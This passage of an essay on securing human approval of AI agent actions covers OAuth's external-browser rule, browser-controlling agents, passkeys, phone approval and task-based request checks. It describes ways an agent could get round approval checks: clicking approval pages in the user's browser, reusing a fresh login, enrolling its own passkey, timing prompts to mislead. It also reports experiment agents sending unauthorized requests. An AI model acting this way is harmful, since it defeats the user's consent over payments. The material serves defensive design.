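| The service enforces the decision | It can hold the money, but has only the client's word for the answer | Depends on the service | Depends on the service, which may be enforcing the agent's click | Depends on the service |
| No other route exists | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Less likely, because the agent can also use the service's website | Depends on the service, since the agent may still reach its website from a laptop |

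The phone column applies only if Dana decides on a page or in an app that the AI client doesn't control. If the maker of her chat application sends the question to its own phone app, she has a second device, but the AI client still displays the question and reports her answer.

A design can also lose the separation for convenience. For voice assistants, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a gateway fetch the details from the confirmation server, read them aloud, listen for Dana's answer and send it back. They allow the gateway to run alongside the agent. In that case, software on the agent's side reads out the question and reports the answer, so the confirmation server receives little more evidence of Dana's approval than a "yes" in the chat would provide.

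### Why OAuth requires an external browser

OAuth had a smaller version of this problem in phone apps. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017; RFC 8252) distinguishes two places where an installed app can open an authorization page. An *external user-agent*, typically the device's normal browser, doesn't let the app access the browser's cookies or read or change the page. In an *embedded user-agent*, a web view that the app hosts, the app can do at least some of these things.

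An app with a typical embedded view can record every keystroke in the login form. It can also submit the consent form without the user's approval, or copy the session cookie and act as the user later. The RFC therefore forbids installed apps from using embedded views for OAuth, and it allows authorization servers to detect and block them.

The ban covers trustworthy apps too. An app that needs only a limited token shouldn't have access to a password, even if the same company runs the app and the authorization server. Embedded views also usually lack an address bar, so people can't check which site they are on and get used to typing passwords without checking.

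A malicious app can still draw a fake browser window. Denniss and Bradley point out that such apps are easier to police once all legitimate apps use the real browser, because any app that imitates a browser is then clearly malicious and an app store can remove it. A server can also require a login factor that works only in a real browser.

These measures keep the requesting app out of the browser, but they depend on the person controlling the browser. The RFC mentions that a malicious program could make itself the default browser. It treats this as a danger well beyond OAuth, and notes that many operating systems require the user to confirm such a change.

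Dana's assistant can follow the RFC's rule and still defeat its purpose. It opens the approval page in her real browser, then uses an extension or its control of the screen to read the page and click. By Denniss and Bradley's definition, that browser is no longer external to the assistant, because the assistant can inspect the page. The payment service cannot easily detect this, because the browser is genuine and a test for embedded views will not flag it.

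An agent that runs commands on Dana's computer under her user account, without further restrictions, may also be able to open many of the files that she can, possibly including her browser's stored data. Hardt's exemption for person servers that only local programs can reach has a related weakness, because an agent running under Dana's account might pass the operating system's access controls.

### Agents in the user's own browser

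Agents of this kind are now ordinary products. OpenAI built a separate browser, Atlas, for its agent and shut it down after about ten months (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). It moved some of the agent features to its desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). By October 2026, the extension could read open tabs, fill in forms and send messages (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, 2026). People who never tried Atlas may therefore have an agent in the browser they use for banking.

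OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for letting Codex operate a Mac, warns that websites may treat the agent's approved clicks as coming from the user's account. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent can reach every site the user is signed in to. It also says users are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

A click from Dana's laptop doesn't show that someone is using it. Since May 2026, Codex has been able to take instructions from a phone and operate apps on a Mac whose screen is off and locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

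### Logged-out browsers and handing back control

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent a browser without the user's sessions. Atlas had a logged-out mode, described in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, in which the agent started without existing cookies and needed specific approval to log in to an account. Similarly, Codex's built-in browser doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI recommends trying this browser first for public pages that need no login.

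Other agents use a browser on the vendor's computers. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a browser that OpenAI keeps separate from the cookies, tabs and passwords on the user's own machine. Google's agent Gemini Spark can also use a remote browser, where it stops when a site asks for a login. If either agent opened Dana's approval page in its remote browser, it would find a login form instead of a "Pay" button.

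This protection ends for any site where Dana signs in through the agent's browser. ChatGPT Work pauses while the user logs in, and the password goes directly to the cloud browser and does not reach the model. The agent keeps the session, however, which stays signed in according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar handover, in which the software takes no screenshots while the person has control, but the cookies persist afterwards.

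It also undermines the check for a recent login. Suppose Dana takes control to sign in to the payment service so that her assistant can download a statement, then hands the browser back. For the next few minutes, the agent could click "Pay" on the approval page and pass the check, because `auth_time` records when she logged in, not who has used the browser since.

### Site permissions and confirmations

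When an agent uses the person's own browser, its vendor can limit where it goes and what it does. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can allow a single action on a site or all actions there, and a company's administrators can block sites even if the user has allowed them. Dana's firm could use these controls to keep the agent off the approval page. That would be easier if the payment service gave the page its own domain, because the firm could then block the page without blocking the whole service.

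Some rules depend on the action. Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases or financial transactions in any mode. It also requires explicit permission before Claude grants an authorization, even in the mode named "Skip all approvals". Google's agent may ask the user to take over for the last step of a financial transaction, and is meant to ask for confirmation before it submits a form. If these rules work as described, neither agent should release Dana's payment by itself.

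Chrome's safeguards for its agent may not always work. According to 9to5Google, Chrome checks the agent's destination against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and asks the user before the agent goes there. Before a purchase, however, the agent "will try to pause". The first check doesn't depend on what the model has read, but the second seems to depend on the agent recognising that it is about to buy something. Google lists purchases without permission among the mistakes its agent might make, and doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will prevent them.

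These confirmations help Dana, but the payment service cannot rely on them. Claude's permission prompt, for example, appears in the extension's side panel or in another Anthropic program, and the service receives only the click that follows. For the service, this is in-band approval again, even though the final click is on a separate page.

### A separate profile or browser

Dana can keep approvals out of the agent's reach by handling them in a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, extensions and saved logins. She would sign in to the payment service only in a profile without the agent's extension, and let the agent work in another.

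This costs nothing, but it relies on Dana to use the right profile. A link from the chat application may open in whichever profile she used last. If that is the agent's profile, she will see a login page and may log in without noticing which profile she is in.

A profile is also a weak barrier against an agent that controls the screen. Codex needs permission to use each app, and two Chrome profiles belong to the same app. A different browser would be safer, because permission to use Chrome doesn't cover Firefox. Even that may not help if the agent can run unrestricted commands on the computer. Giving the agent a separate user account or a separate computer provides stronger protection but is less convenient.

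### A fingerprint for every approval

The payment service can't control how Dana sets up her browser, but it can require a passkey with user verification for each payment, even if she logged in five minutes earlier. The agent could still click "Pay $1,200.00", but the service would then wait for a signature that needs Dana's fingerprint, face or PIN.

OpenAI draws a similar line on the Mac itself, where Codex can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the system's security and privacy prompts.

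This is probably the most useful protection on a shared machine, because an agent can't satisfy it by clicking alone. A fingerprint or face scan is better than a PIN, since an agent that can see the screen and use the keyboard might learn the PIN and type it. The service must also protect the registration of new passkeys, because an agent that could add its own from Dana's signed-in session could sign the next payment without her.

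User verification is weaker evidence that Dana understood what she approved, because she still reads the payment details on a web page that the agent may be able to change. The agent also decides when the prompt appears. If it clicks "Pay" just as she expects to log in to the same service, she might touch the sensor without realising that she is approving a payment.

Hossen's experiment doesn't show how much a fresh login or confirmation at the moment of approval would help, because the test site didn't require one.

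### A separate phone

Moving the approval to Dana's phone solves more of the problem. The laptop agent can't read the phone's cookies, press its buttons or rewrite the page she sees there. Google's auto browse feature wasn't available in Gemini on iPhones or iPads, according to its help page. A phone remains a good choice only while no agent on it can operate its browser, so this advice may become outdated.

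The two devices may also be less separate than they look. Many people receive the same e-mail on both and copy text messages from one to the other. Some laptops can display and control a phone's screen. Dana's assistant reads the firm's mail, so it would see an approval link or login code sent to that address. The link alone is harmless if the page requires her passkey, but a login code could be enough for the assistant to log in.

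Account recovery needs the same care. If clicking a link in an e-mail is enough to replace Dana's registered phone, anything that can read her mail can enrol a new one. The payment service could require her existing passkey for such changes, or make her wait a few days and notify her old phone in the meantime. The delay would inconvenience her if she had lost her phone, but it would give her time to object to a change she didn't request.

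Requiring a phone with a passkey seems reasonable for a $1,200 payment, but it would be excessive for every small change an agent makes to a document. It also excludes people without a suitable phone. They could use a security key with its own fingerprint reader, but they would still have to trust the computer's screen.

### Checking the request against the task

A service can also check the agent's requests against the user's instructions. In Hossen's design, the service receives a list of permitted actions before the agent opens any web page. An entry for an access grant, for example, specifies the application and the account. The service refuses any request that isn't on the list.

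The check rejected the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs where it was used, and allowed the action in all 73 control runs where the user's task had named that action. The agents sent unauthorized requests as readily as before, so the improvement came entirely from the service. The approach is attractive because it doesn't require a model that nobody can deceive.

The check requires the service to recognise that an agent is driving the session and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. Hossen's test server could do both from the start, but a real payment service would need the AI client or the user's firm to cooperate. The check also covers only the pages and interfaces where the service installs it, so an agent could look for another way to get the same result.

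Something also has to turn the user's words into a list of what they permit. The experiment used a simple program that recognised two fixed forms of request and treated everything else as permitting nothing. A program that handled ordinary language would sometimes permit actions the user hadn't asked for and refuse ones they had. Vague instructions would be a problem even if the program made no mistakes. If Dana tells her assistant to "pay whatever comes in", no payee or amount follows from her words, so under Hossen's rule the service would refuse every payment until she was more specific.

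If she has already seen the invoice, she could enter the supplier and amount on the payment service's site before the assistant starts, which more or less approves the payment in advance. This works well for an invoice on her desk, but it can't help with one that arrives while she is on the train.

A refusal may not prevent the access either. In 49 of 53 access-grant runs where the service had refused the agent, the agent's closing report listed approving the access as a next step for the user. Dana might follow that advice and approve the access herself, which she has every right to do. The service should therefore show her directly what it refused and why, instead of leaving the explanation to the agent.

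### Who should host the approval page?

So far, Dana has approved the payment on the payment service's own page. She doesn't have to trust anyone new with her money, because the service already holds it. The service also has the exact order and the payment history, which are the most useful things to show her. Rosenberg and colleagues expect many services to work this way.

The arrangement is less convenient for Dana if she uses many services, because she has to learn what each one's genuine page looks like. Some hosts may also have a reason to influence her answer. An online shop earns money when she approves a purchase, so it might make "Refuse" hard to find. A payment service that charges for each transfer has the same incentive, though probably a weaker one.

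An identity provider, a company that handles logins for other services, is another natural host for the approval page because it already authenticates Dana and can reach her phone. But it knows only what the service sends it about the payment, so the page will be vague if the request is. It may also learn whom the firm pays and how much.

The maker of the AI client could also host the approval page. This might stop a deceived model, as long as the agent couldn't operate the page. But the payment service would then depend on one company for both the request and the approval, so a fault in that company's systems could affect both.

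CHEQ and AAuth would let the person choose the host. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine an independent organisation, something like Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Dana would see the same kind of page for every service and have a single record of her decisions. They admit that this requirement is "potentially controversial". One difficulty is that the payment service must know and trust the server Dana chooses. CHEQ assumes that it does, and that Dana has an account with both. A payment service that might have to refund fraudulent payments will probably accept only a short list of servers, which limits her choice.

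A shared approval server also concentrates the risk. Suppose Dana's firm uses 12 services. If each hosts its own approval page, an attacker who breaks into one page can forge approvals for that service. If all 12 accept the same approval server, a single break-in affects all of them and every other customer of that server. An outage would also delay approvals for all of them.

Hardt calls AAuth's person server a high-value target because it sees every authorization in a mission, and someone who stole its signing key could forge identity claims for every service that accepts it. Hardt's draft requires access controls, audit logs and monitoring. It also lets people move to another server at any time, and lets a server delegate logins or policy decisions to other companies.

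If Dana comes to distrust her host, she can protect herself by moving to another, but moving doesn't undo a break-in she hears about afterwards. Splitting the work between companies means no single company does everything, although the person server still gives the final answer.

The service can depend less on a shared server by applying its own rules, as Hardt requires of services that accept a person server's assertions. For example, it might refuse a first payment to an unknown account even if the server reports that Dana approved it. For large payments, it could also require a passkey signature over the payment details. The server can't forge that signature unless it also controls the directory of keys.

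But the server would still generate the page, so an attacker who controlled the server could show Dana one payment and have her sign another. For an irreversible payment, the firm has good reason to prefer the payment service's own page, or to have that service show the amount and account again on Dana's phone before sending the money.
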